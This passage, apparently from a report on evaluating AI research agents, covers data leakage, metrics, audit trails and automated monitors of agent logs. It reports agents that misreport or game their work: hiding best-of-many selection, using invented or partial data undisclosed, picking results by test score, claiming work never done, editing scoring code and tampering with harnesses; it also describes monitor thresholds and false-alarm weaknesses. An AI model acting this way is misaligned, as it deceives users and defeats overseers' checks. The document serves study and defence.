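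Language models mostly did the same. Four small, locally run models each chose at least one leaking column, both with a neutral prompt and with one that stressed accuracy. Bao and colleagues then gave larger commercial models different instructions on the synthetic task. The table shows how many of ten runs leaked.

| Instruction | DeepSeek V3, August | GPT-4o, August | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September | GPT-6 Astra, September |
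|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the score, with no prediction time given | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a warning that a verifier will check for leakage | 5 | 0 | Not run | Not run |
| Revise the model after feedback from the verifier | 0 | 0 | Not run | Not run |

The agents in the top row maximised the score as asked, and nobody had told them when the prediction would be made, so their results don't show disobedience. An agent could still work out that a prediction of death is useless once the patient has left hospital. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in a small test through a chat interface, with three runs per condition. It confirmed that the leaking columns raised the score and then excluded them, even without being told to.

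For the September models, one sentence about the prediction time prevented leakage in all 20 runs, but ten clean runs of one model are compatible with a leakage rate of up to 31%. The improvement since August is also hard to interpret, because the models, their interfaces and parts of the test software all changed, and Bao and colleagues no longer have the raw records of the August runs. Many outputs in the first September batch for DeepSeek were unreadable, so they replaced it with a second batch that allowed more steps. The readable outputs from the first batch agree with the second.

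### Why the choice of metric matters

How large a leak looks depends on the metric. LeakBench reports two, and both judge how well a model ranks patients by risk.

The ROC area, which is the AUC used in the flight-delay experiment, is the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. A random ranking scores 0.5. The area under the precision–recall curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. When a model flags the patients above some risk threshold, recall is the share of deaths it flags, and precision is the share of flagged patients who die. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. A random ranking has a precision–recall area about equal to the share of patients who die.

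If the share who die is π, the recall is *r* and the model also flags a share *f* of survivors, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1−π)*f*)

Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 admissions end in death, and a model flags half of the deaths and 5% of the survivors. It raises 1,000 correct alarms and 4,900 false ones, so its precision is 17%. If a leaking column cuts the share of flagged survivors from 5% to 1%, the false alarms fall to 980 and the precision triples to 51%.

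The ROC area changes little, because it equals 1 minus the average of *f* over all levels of recall. Even if *f* fell by 4 percentage points at every level, the area would rise by only 0.04. Precision changes more because deaths are rare. With equal numbers of deaths and survivors, the same change in *f* would raise precision only from 91% to 98%.

The results on real patients follow this pattern. On MIMIC-IV, leakage raised the precision–recall area by 0.38 but the ROC area by only 0.07. In a single run on the Chinese hospital data, an agent built on a small Qwen model reached a precision–recall area of 0.28. When Bao and colleagues refitted its pipeline without the leaking columns, the area fell to 0.14. The reported score was therefore twice what the hospitals would get, though 0.14 is still far better than the 0.005 of a random ranking. The same agent dropped the leaking columns when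 told to predict at admission.

Leakage can also distort judgements about whether a model is worth using. Net benefit is the share of patients correctly flagged minus a penalty for false alarms. At a threshold of 5% risk, 19 false alarms cancel one correct alarm. At that threshold, the leaking model on MIMIC-IV appeared to give a net benefit of 13.8 correct alarms per 1,000 admissions, compared with 8.5 without the leaking columns.

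A user can't detect the leak from either area alone. A precision–recall area of 0.28 doesn't look suspicious on a task where deaths are this rare, and neither does a ROC area of 0.86. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) lists common warning signs of leakage, such as unusually high accuracy, almost no confusion between classes, and training and test curves that move closely together. The leaking models that the small local language models built had ROC areas between 0.80 and 0.86, which would not seem unusually high.

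Asking the agent to optimise the area under the precision–recall curve doesn't help either. Bao and colleagues repeated their selection procedure with that objective, and it again chose every leaking column in all ten runs. The metric is useful only after someone refits the model without the doubtful columns, because the change in its value shows how much of the result depended on them.

### The right answer from the wrong method

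A correct score can still mislead the user. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight agents on 100 tasks based on published science, and had an AI judge search the code, data, logs and reports for 45 kinds of failure. In 43.8% of the 800 runs, the judge found that the agent was "right for the wrong reason", which they define as reaching the target through hidden bugs, data leaks or luck instead of a sound method.

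This figure includes bugs and luck, so it isn't a leakage rate. It also depends on the judge's accuracy. When three experts labelled 50 of the runs, 85% of the judge's alarms were correct and it found 81% of the failures. These percentages cover all 45 kinds of failure together, and Fei and colleagues don't report how accurate the judge was on this kind.

The score can't show whether leakage affected a result. In a task on trade, an agent found the original paper, described its design as one it could replicate, and then used a different measure and a different statistical test. It received the full score of 1.0 because its conclusion pointed in the same direction as the paper's.

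In another task, an agent had to learn to solve differential equations from example solutions, and the score depended on its error on new inputs. The task's README gave the exact solution to one of the equations, sin(π*x*). The agent's script returned this formula without reading the training data. The held-out error was close to zero, and more held-out inputs for that equation would have given the same result. But the user wanted a method that learns from data, and this script learned nothing that would help with a different equation.

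A similar problem affects benchmarks of the agents themselves. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may have access to the winning solutions for the competition it is attempting. Published descriptions of agents that search the web don't mention limiting the search to material about other tasks, and descriptions of agents that use collections of past solutions typically don't specify whether the target tasks were excluded. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next can also carry over information that it should not yet have, unless the tasks run in a suitable order. The resulting pipeline may be good for its competition, and its held-out score may be accurate, but the score is weaker evidence of how the agent will do on a user's private data, for which nobody has published a solution.

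### Splitting by group or time

The usual remedy for related records is to keep each group on one side of the split, but the user has to decide what the groups are. If a hospital will use the model on new patients, each patient's records should stay together, and if new hospitals will use it, whole hospitals should be held out. On the Chinese data, the ROC area was 0.925 over all patients and 0.866 at the worst hospital, so a pooled score would overstate performance at that hospital even without leakage.

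Splitting by group leaves fewer independent units than there are records. Bao and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for the leaking model's net benefit on the Chinese data. The interval was 2.2 to 2.6 per 1,000 admissions when they treated patients as independent, and 1.3 to 3.5, more than five times as wide, when they treated hospitals as independent. They regard even the wider interval as a rough warning, because there were only 12 hospitals. A user with data from three shops or two factories can't learn much about a new one from any split.

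For forecasts, the model should be trained on records from before some date and tested on records from after it. A lower score on this test doesn't prove that the earlier score came from leakage, because conditions may have changed, as they may have between the 2006 and 2007 flights. Neither kind of split catches a feature recorded after the outcome, such as length of stay, because the feature is also in the next year's records and in other hospitals' records.

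### Checking when each feature becomes known

The most direct check is to ask when each column's value is first recorded and whether anyone can change it later. This requires knowing how the organisation collects its data, which the agent and the person who commissioned the model may both not know. *REFORMS* notes that some datasets have so many features that it is hard to examine each one, which also makes an illegitimate feature more likely to be included.

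Once someone has recorded these times, a program can flag and remove the leaking columns. In LeakBench, dropping the flagged columns and refitting the model removed the leak in all ten runs, without another language model. Telling an agent what was wrong also worked. In three runs with each type of feedback, a small Qwen model corrected its choices after the verifier named the columns or stated the rule about prediction time, but never after a bare notice of failure or a request to try again.

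A list of forbidden column names is a much weaker safeguard against leakage than a verifier that looks up where each value comes from. Bao and colleagues gave the leaking columns harmless names, such as "severity_index" for length of stay. The selection procedure still chose them every time, because their values were just as useful. The list caught the leak in none of the ten runs, while the verifier caught it in all ten. An agent can also hide a leak unintentionally by combining several columns into a new feature. In an early run, Claude built counts that included a leaking variable, and the verifier rejected them.

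The verifier made no errors on 90 test cases, but Bao and colleagues wrote those cases themselves. No independent clinicians have confirmed the team's decisions about which columns are available at which time. Small error rates also add up across columns. When the team made the verifier miss 20% of leaking columns, some leakage remained in 60% of runs. This is close to the 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of missing at least one of three leaking columns.

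The verifier also relies on the agent's declaration of a feature's sources, so a false declaration passes. It can detect leaks in the preparation code only if they appear as a declared feature. Some agents have a separate checker for those leaks. MARS, for example, checks for leakage between its training and validation sets. Such a checker can detect that a script rescales the data before splitting them, or that the same record appears in both sets. It can't detect from the code alone that a hospital fills in a column only after the patient has left. A user therefore needs both kinds of check, and neither would detect an outcome that was recorded wrongly.

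### Fresh data

The most convincing test is to run the finished model on new cases as they arrive, save its inputs and predictions at that moment, and wait for the outcomes. If the user instead exports the same cases from the database a month later, the columns recorded after the outcome will have been filled in, and the model will look as good as it did on the held-out data.

This test covers every leak in the table above, provided the new cases include no one from the training data and nobody filters them by outcome. It can't identify which leak caused a drop. The score may also drop because the new cases are harder, as with the new test images that Recht and colleagues collected.

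It is also slow when the outcome is rare. At the Chinese hospitals, where 0.52% of patients died, collecting 100 deaths would take about 19,000 admissions. Even then, if the model flagged half of those deaths, the 95% range for its true recall would be about 40% to 60%. A user who can't wait that long has to rely on checking when each feature becomes known, which needs no new patients.

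## Audit trails and what the final report leaves out

A user needs to know that the agent used a column before they can check when that column's value becomes known. The agent's final report may omit this, as well as failed attempts or a change of data halfway through. The most familiar omission is selective reporting, in which an agent runs an experiment several times and reports the best result as if it were the only one.

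Suppose an agent runs a new training script with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The scores average 81% with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the best of the ten will be about 82.5%. A single run of the old script also scores 81%. If the agent reports only 81% and 82.5%, the user will credit the new script with an improvement that came from running it ten times. A held-out score doesn't fully correct this, because the best run may have produced a better model, as in the flight-delay experiment, but a user who retrains with the script next month should still expect about 81%.

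*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, a study from the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection briefly or not at all, although the transcripts show that they were aware of it. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared when the selection that went beyond the task's scope was removed.

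### Four faults in two AI scientist systems

An AI scientist system is an agent that develops a research idea, runs the experiments and writes a paper about them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four faults: choosing favourable datasets, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and picking results by their test scores.

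The task was invented so that it couldn't have appeared in the language models' training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

To test how the systems choose datasets, the researchers offered 20 versions of the task, in random order and under meaningless names, and asked for four. Each version was listed with the best accuracy so far, which was higher for easier versions. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty. In 82.4% of the 945 runs that made a choice, it took the first four on the list. Random selection would pick those four about once in 4,845 runs. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy data. The easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47.1% of its choices when the best accuracies were shown and 18.0% when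 they weren't.

To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that has learned the rule perfectly gets every flipped label wrong, so a score clearly above 80% or 70%, respectively, suggests a problem. They found no sign of training on test data in 20 runs of each system, but they did find undisclosed changes to the data. Agent Laboratory evaluated its model on only part of the data in one run and made up a dataset to speed up its work in another. It disclosed neither change in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or invented data in five runs, and in four of them it reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. It sometimes left these changes out of its papers too.

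The metrics test offered two equally valid versions of accuracy, one weighted towards examples with many different shapes and the other towards examples with many colours. The team added wrong labels that lowered one score more than the other. Neither system consistently picked the metric with the higher score. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-weighted score in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, and usually reported both when the prompt listed it second. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither score in 16 of 40 runs and used its own measures instead.

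The most serious fault was that the systems can see the test scores when they choose among finished experiments. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, choosing experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. Each column below covers 200 choices.

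| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't measure how much they inflate the results in the systems' papers. The systems ran on language models from 2025 or earlier, but a newer model would have the same problem unless it no longer received the test scores. When the magazine Undark (2026) described the work of Shah's team, Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist v2, did not respond to its request for comment.

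### Finding the faults from the paper or from the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested how many of these faults an outside auditor could find. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged the projects either from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 74.0% |
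| Faulty projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor did about as well as a coin toss when given only the paper. Adding the records helped most with data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%, but the experiment's design explains part of that gain. Neither system had leaked test data, so the team created these examples by editing the code and logs, apparently without changing the papers. If so, the papers contained no evidence of the leakage for an auditor to find. Accuracy on results picked by test score, a fault that both systems commit on their own, rose from 53.5% to 70.0%, which is probably a fairer measure of what the records add.

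Even with the logs, the auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten were faulty, about 22% of the projects it flagged would be faulty.

### 135 papers and 114 integrity failures

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, several US national laboratories and other institutions, reports a much larger test of newer agents. The team asked ten scientists to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a good follow-up would have to contain. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. For each problem, they received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of these requirements, and had to submit a new paper with its code and logs.

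Each problem had its own integrity checklist, with items such as whether the numbers in the paper trace back to the logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the four gradings passed it. A submission with even one failed item had an integrity defect. By this definition 114 of the 135 submissions were defective, and none of the 135 met all of the scientists' conditions. Many had several kinds of defect:

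| Defect | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

The definition of a pass is strict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who reanalysed the gradings, counted 2,376 checklist items, about 18 per submission, and found that 469 had failed. If a submission could pass with 90% of its items, which usually means one failure, 31 would have passed instead of 21. The number of passes also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, 12 passed instead of six.

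Typical defects were small and specific. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. A careful reader of the manuscript would have no reason to doubt either number. Lee and colleagues' main results include no comparison with a judge who saw only the manuscripts. But the two most common defects are conflicts between the paper and something outside it, so even a clear and consistent paper can have them.

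A reported number can appear in an agent's files without supporting the result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 reported results by hand and found 53 without proper support. In 47 of those cases, the number was in the files but belonged to something else. One agent reported a baseline's result as that of its new method, and another reported a standard deviation as an average error. One reported result, 1.57, was the number of seconds a step had taken. A search for the value alone accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The labellers belonged to the research team, though they didn't see the verdicts of the software they were testing.

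Most of these errors, then, were real results attributed to the wrong experiment, so a reader needs to know which run produced each number.

### What to record

An audit trail is a record of what the agent tried, including the data, code and result of each attempt, that the agent cannot alter. A user shouldn't rely on the agent to keep this record. In the study *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions did not meet the requirements for files and records, such as a dated plan and a training log for each seed, even though the instructions listed them.

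A usable trail has at least these fields:

| Field | What to record | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Every run, including crashes and abandoned runs, with its time and result | Whether the reported result is the best of many |
| Code version | An identifier for the exact code of each run | Which change came with which gain |
| Data | The source of every file, and its fingerprint | Whether the agent added, removed or invented records |
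| Split | A fingerprint of the list of records in each set | Whether two scores come from the same records |
| Random seed | The seed of every run | Whether a gain holds up with other seeds |
| Validation queries | A running count of the scores or replies sent to the agent | How much selection inflation to expect |
| Scorer | The program that computed each score, and its version | Whether the agent could have influenced the score |
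| Human interventions | Every hint, instruction or manual change, with its time | Whether a person passed on hidden results |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint, so two runs with matching data fingerprints used the same data.

An audit trail should include failed runs because agents sometimes work around a failure without reporting it. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes log analyses in which agents responded to a failed run by generating placeholder data, then reported results as if the analysis had worked. A complete trail would show the crash, followed by a run on a data file with no outside source.

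Reviewers also need a plan to compare with the list of attempts. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then based its completion check on the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing.

Counting validation queries is harder than counting runs, because a single script can train 50 models, score them all and print only the best result. The count is reliable only if the validation labels are outside the agent's workspace, so that the agent can get scores only from the program that counts the queries.

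Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend storing each result in a file under a descriptive name and having the report insert it from there, so that numbers don't end up in the wrong place. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they found.

### Why the agent must not be able to edit the trail

The program that runs the agent's scripts should write the audit trail, in storage that the agent can't change. The agents in *RewardHackingAgents* often tried to alter scoring code that they could edit, and an ordinary log file is just as easy to edit. An agent can also damage the record without meaning to mislead anyone, for example by deleting failed runs to tidy up or by saving new results over old ones. If it deletes 40 of 50 attempts, the remaining log looks like a complete record of ten, and the user will underestimate the selection inflation.

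Chaining the entries makes later changes visible. For each new entry *e*ᵢ, the program computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where H is the fingerprint function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint stored with the previous entry. Deleting or changing attempt 7 breaks the match from that point on. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every fingerprint, so the user should keep a copy of the latest one elsewhere. The chain protects only what the program recorded. It can't reveal a run that took place outside the program's view.

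### Tracing a gain to its cause

Suppose an agent working on the census task, with 1,000 validation records, reports that grouping occupations raised accuracy from 81.0% to 83.5%. The trail contains five attempts, all with the same data fingerprint and the same scorer:

| Attempt | Code | Split | Seed | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting script | A | 1 | 81.0% |
| 2 | Occupation groups | A | 1 | 80.8% |
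| 3 | Occupation groups | A | 2 | Crashed |
| 4 | Occupation groups | A | 3 | 81.3% |
| 5 | Occupation groups | B | 3 | 83.5% |

The report compares attempt 5 with attempt 1, but those two differ in code, split and seed. The effect of a single change is easier to see in pairs that differ in only one field. Attempts 1 and 2 differ only in the code, and grouping occupations lowered the score by 0.2 points. Attempts 4 and 5 differ only in the split, and the score rose by 2.2 points. Nearly all of the gain therefore appeared when the agent changed the validation records.

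To confirm this, the reader reruns the starting script on split B with seed 3, and it scores 83.3%. On the same records, grouping occupations adds 0.2 points, or two people out of 1,000. Split B happens to be easier, and chance alone could explain that, since two separate sets of 1,000 records can differ by up to about 3.4 points by chance. Without the split field, the reader would have had no reason to rerun the script.

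### Evidence-grounded oversight

A real trail may contain thousands of steps, and the one that matters may be a single line in a tool's output. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, developed a method for finding such steps and tying every warning to its source. For a record of an agent's work, it goes as follows:

1. A program cuts the record into pieces of evidence, such as a paragraph the agent wrote or a command with its output. Each piece keeps its original text, its location and an identifier.
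2. The program groups the pieces into behaviours. Each behaviour links what the user asked for, what the agent did and what came back.
3. It groups related behaviours by task and marks the connections between tasks. No language model takes part up to this point, so the same record always gives the same result.
4. A language model, called the monitor, reads the organised record and names a decision that the user should check. It has to cite the identifiers of the supporting evidence.
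5. The program verifies that the cited pieces exist.

The user can then open the cited evidence instead of trusting the monitor's summary. Someone still has to read that evidence, because Step 5 doesn't establish that it supports the warning.

In one test, Sun and colleagues took 100 real programming sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, cut each record off just before the objection, and asked the monitor to find the decision that prompted it. With the plain record, the eight language models tested cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. With the organised record, they did so in 37% to 61%. All eight improved, by 3 to 12 percentage points.

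Sun and colleagues tested whether such warnings change what an agent does by building the method into OpenAI's coding agent Codex and trying it on five research tasks adapted from publicly documented problems. In one task, Codex had to choose between configurations of a classifier. The baseline got 86 of 120 validation records right. The best candidate, which was trained on 80 additional samples, got 90 right, a gain of 3.33 percentage points. Without the review, Codex delivered this candidate and reported the gain. With the review, it traced the additional samples to their source and found that eight of them were slightly altered copies of validation records. It told the user about the leak and delivered the baseline.

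The 3.33-point gain is only four more correct answers, and the leak may not explain all of them. If the eight copied records were typical, the baseline would have got about six of them right, so memorising all eight would add only about two correct answers. The rest could be luck or a real benefit from the other 72 samples. A rerun with only those 72 would help separate these explanations, but the case record doesn't include one. Codex was still right to reject the gain as evidence, because it couldn't tell how much of it would carry over to new data.

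In another case, a training method called momentum SGD got 215 of 240 validation records right, while plain SGD got 205. The agent had tried 99 settings for the first and one for the second. If 99 settings were equally good and their errors were unrelated, chance alone would make the best score on 240 records about 5.7 points too high, more than the observed gain of 4.2 points. In practice, settings of the same method make similar mistakes, so the inflation was probably smaller. With the review, Codex kept the higher-scoring configuration but told the user that the unequal search could explain the difference.

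The review also led Codex to ask which of two metrics mattered more before choosing a configuration. In a fourth case, it withdrew its claim to have tested a live service because it had only reused a stored response. In the fifth, it corrected a change in the random draws and repeated the experiment. The new method still beat the baseline, so finding a fault in the record doesn't always reverse the conclusion.

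These cases illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how often it helps, since Sun and colleagues ran each task once with the review and once without. The review also gave Codex a checklist covering data separation and fair comparisons, and the checklist alone might have produced some of the same corrections.

### What a complete trail can't settle

Long records are hard to use even for software. In the programming sessions, three of the monitors found correct evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of records, but only 42% of the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the figure for the longest third to 53%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checking program ran out of time on 15 of the 135 submissions because the result files were very large, and another 16 submissions exceeded the team's 10-gigabyte storage limit.

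Access to the right evidence isn't always enough either. Each of those three monitors failed to identify the decision fully in more than half of the 100 sessions. Sun and colleagues examined these failures and found that the relevant events had been in the input every time.

An audit trail can also be complete and accurate while the method it records is wrong. If an agent predicts hospital deaths from length of stay, which isn't known until the patient dies or is discharged, every number in its report can still match its source in the trail. The trail helps only by listing the columns the agent used, which a reader who knows the hospital's records can check.

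The agent's explanations deserve less trust than the record of its actions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that a language model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. An explanation can also be sincere but incomplete. In the case with the changed random draws, Codex without the review reported that it had used the same configuration and seed as the baseline. The seed was the same, but after an error the agent had switched to a backup procedure that used one stream of random numbers for all 24 problems instead of a separate stream for each. The agent's account left out this change, which was visible in the code.

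## Automated review of intermediate decisions

When an agent has logged thousands of steps, the user will usually have software review the log first. An ordinary program can check it for known faults, or a second language model can read it and give an opinion. Both kinds of review examine how the agent made each decision rather than how the decision affected the score. On the census task, for example, a reviewer should flag the agent's choice of features if it used all 1,000 records to make it, even if this did not change the accuracy.

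### From the record to an alarm

Studies differ in how much information they give automated reviewers. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, has two language models judge each run using the agent's file reads and writes, its calls to the evaluator, its final script, its written summary and a set of recomputed scores. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) withholds the checking program's output from its monitors and marks everything the agent wrote as untrusted, presumably so that the agent's account doesn't influence the verdict.

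A monitor can judge a whole run or single steps. *RH-Detect* (2026) uses a single score from 0 to 100 for the probability that the user would want to hear about a possible exploit in the transcript. The monitor in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gets a transcript with numbered commands and must list exactly the commands that carried out the exploit. A list is more useful to a user, who can check the commands and disagree.

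An alarm also needs a cut-off score. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audits 1,300 runs on long programming tasks using a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Honest work scores near 0, a first suspicious action such as probing the checking program scores about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in the submitted work scores at least 0.85. An alarm with a cut-off of 0.3 would also alert the user to agents that probed the checking program and then worked honestly.

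A cut-off that works well for one kind of task may work poorly for another. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a rule that accumulates suspicion over a run. The rule contributed eight detections and one false alarm on one set of runs, but two detections and five false alarms on another.

### Rating each decision

Du and colleagues designed a reviewer specifically for machine-learning pipelines, which they call the Evaluation Agent. It receives the data with its splits, the task description, the agent's log of decisions, and the code, models and settings from the run. It reads them after the run has ended and can't influence it. Five criteria apply to every decision:

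| Criterion | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Does the choice suit the data and the task? |
| Consistency | Does it fit the agent's earlier decisions? |
| Completeness | Does it cover everything relevant? |
| Efficiency | Is the computing cost reasonable? |
| Risk | Could it cause leakage, overfitting or similar problems? |

Each decision gets a quality score from 0 to 100, some tags and a written explanation. The tool raises an alarm if the risk score falls below 60, where a lower score means more risk. (Elsewhere the paper describes leakage as raising the risk score, so anyone copying the scheme should settle the direction first.)

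Du and colleagues tried the tool on AIDE, whose logs expose individual decisions. Natural mistakes were sparse and nobody had labelled them, so the team planted its own. On each of five datasets, the tool reviewed ten sound decisions and 15 faulty ones. The faults included rescaling the data before splitting them, fitting an encoder on test records, using the target to build a feature, and training a deep network on a small dataset. The paper's precision and recall figures correspond to these counts:

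| Dataset | Faults caught (of 15) | Faults missed | False alarms (on 10 sound decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Census income | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Titanic | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| California housing | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 68 of 75 | 7 | 5 of 50 |

Recall was therefore 91% and precision 93% (68 of 73 alarms), while 10% of the sound decisions raised an alarm.

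These results are weaker evidence than they look. Du and colleagues describe the ratings as the work of a language model, but they explain later, in a passage on running costs, that the experiments used fixed rules with random noise added. The same team planted the faults and wrote the rules for finding them. Over 500 repetitions with different noise, the average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.895. Only 14.4% of the repetitions reached 0.919, the paper's main result.

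The descriptions of the seven missed faults contained no explicit sign of bad practice. Three of these faults were subtle encoding errors on the credit data. Real agents tend to present their mistakes as sensible choices, if they mention them at all, so rules like these would probably miss more faults in ordinary work.

Another part of the tool compares the agent's stated reasons with its logs. It judged 45 of 60 short passages correctly (75%). But 48 of the 60 were flawed, so rejecting every passage would have scored 80%. The result is therefore poor, unless a correct judgement also required identifying the right type of error. The tool did worst on passages in which the stated reason didn't match the action, judging six of 12 correctly. The Codex report that left out the changed random draws had this type of fault.

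### When few decisions are faulty

In the test, 60% of the decisions were faulty. If only 5% were faulty and the tool's error rates stayed the same, then in 1,000 decisions it would catch about 45 of the 50 faulty ones. It would also wrongly flag 10% of the 950 sound ones, or 95. About two in three flags would therefore be false alarms.

| Share of decisions that are faulty | Correct alarms per 1,000 decisions | False alarms per 1,000 decisions | Share of alarms that are false |
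|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 544 | 40 | 7% |
| 20% | 181 | 80 | 31% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |

The 10% rate comes from only five alarms on 50 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. Across that range, if 5% of decisions were faulty, between about half and four fifths of the alarms would be false.

The review would still save work, because the 140 alarms contain 45 of the 50 faults, and only about one in 180 of the decisions without an alarm is faulty. But reducing false alarms would make the alarms more reliable than catching more faults would. Catching every fault would lower the share of alarms that are false only from 68% to 66%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would lower it to 17%.

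*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a small language model fine-tuned to locate tampering in the software that runs an agent. Fine-tuning raised recall on planted cases from 48.2% to 83.4%, but the false-positive rate reached 81.2%. If 5% of cases involved tampering, about 5% of the model's alarms would be correct, which is no better than picking cases at random.

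### Checks that run as code

A program can test what happened to the data directly, without relying on a description of it. Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, built such tests into an environment for agents that model tables of data. A typical run with stages goes like this:

1. The evaluator splits the data and keeps the validation labels and the test data private.
2. The agent receives the training labels and the features of the validation records. It works in stages, such as planning, inspecting the data, modelling and repairing code.
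3. Hidden validators, which are small programs, check the agent's work. They test whether the raw data are intact, whether the agent used the target as a feature, and whether it fitted anything on validation or test records or accessed private data.
4. The agent gets only a general hint about the stage that has a problem, and a validation score when it asks for validation. It never learns which check it failed.
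5. The agent submits a function or pipeline that works on raw inputs. The evaluator runs it in a fresh environment, which tests reproducibility, and scores it once on the hidden test data.

Tsymbalov and colleagues ran 7,000 episodes with eight language models and ten tasks to compare several ways of organising the agent's work. Each row below covers 480 episodes. A critical error is target leakage, access to private data, tampering with the raw data, or refitting a model on training and validation records together. Quality is 0 for a trivial model and 1 for a reference solution, and an episode without a final score counts as 0.

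| Way of working | Episodes that followed the protocol | Episodes with a critical error | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 88.8% | 4 | 0.536 |
| Continuous work without stages | 69.2% | 5 | 0.527 |
| Independent restarts | 96.5% | 25 | 0.672 |
| More restarts, up to a similar number of model calls | 95.8% | 34 | 0.686 |
| Stages in a fixed order | 84.2% | 0 | 0.655 |
| Stages in an order the agent chooses | 96.9% | 1 | 0.754 |

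The restarts produced the most critical errors, all of them forms of leakage. Much of this may come from making more attempts. The two restart methods used about three and seven more model calls per episode than a single attempt. If every call were a separate attempt with the single attempt's 0.8% risk of a critical error, the chance of at least one such error would be 3.3% in four attempts and 6.5% in eight. The observed rates were 5.2% and 7.1%.

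The agent that chose its own order of stages used about as many calls as the second restart method and made only one critical error. This suggests that stages and hints help, although the counts include only errors that the validators can detect. Tsymbalov and colleagues also told the agents to use small, manually configured models, so a long search for a higher score might lead to errors that didn't arise in this test.

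Passing the checks doesn't make a model good. The environment calculates a reward for the agent's work, which before penalties is

*w* = 0.55 × performance + 0.15 × planning + 0.30 × code checks

An agent can offset a loss of 0.10 on performance by gaining 0.19 on the code checks. When Tsymbalov and colleagues told agents to maximise the reward, the reward rose by at most 0.014, while quality on the hidden test fell by 0.04 to 0.05. In another 120 episodes, agents acted as adversaries of the validators. The validators recorded no critical errors, and only the hidden test showed that quality had fallen by 0.083.

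### What code can test and what needs judgement

Code can test a fault if someone can state it as a rule about data, files or predictions. Many decisions contain one part that fits such a rule and another that doesn't:

| Decision | What a program can test | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling or encoding | Whether the step used validation or test records | Whether the transformation suits the field |
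| Splitting by group | Whether a patient appears on both sides | Whether patients, doctors or hospitals are the right groups |
| Splitting by time | Whether every training record is older than every test record | Whether users will apply the model to future cases |
| Choosing features | Whether a column's recorded time is later than the prediction | Whether the recorded time is right |
| Training | Whether a rerun gives the same predictions | Whether the model is too complicated for the data |
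| Choosing a metric | Whether the code computes it correctly | Whether it measures what the user cares about |

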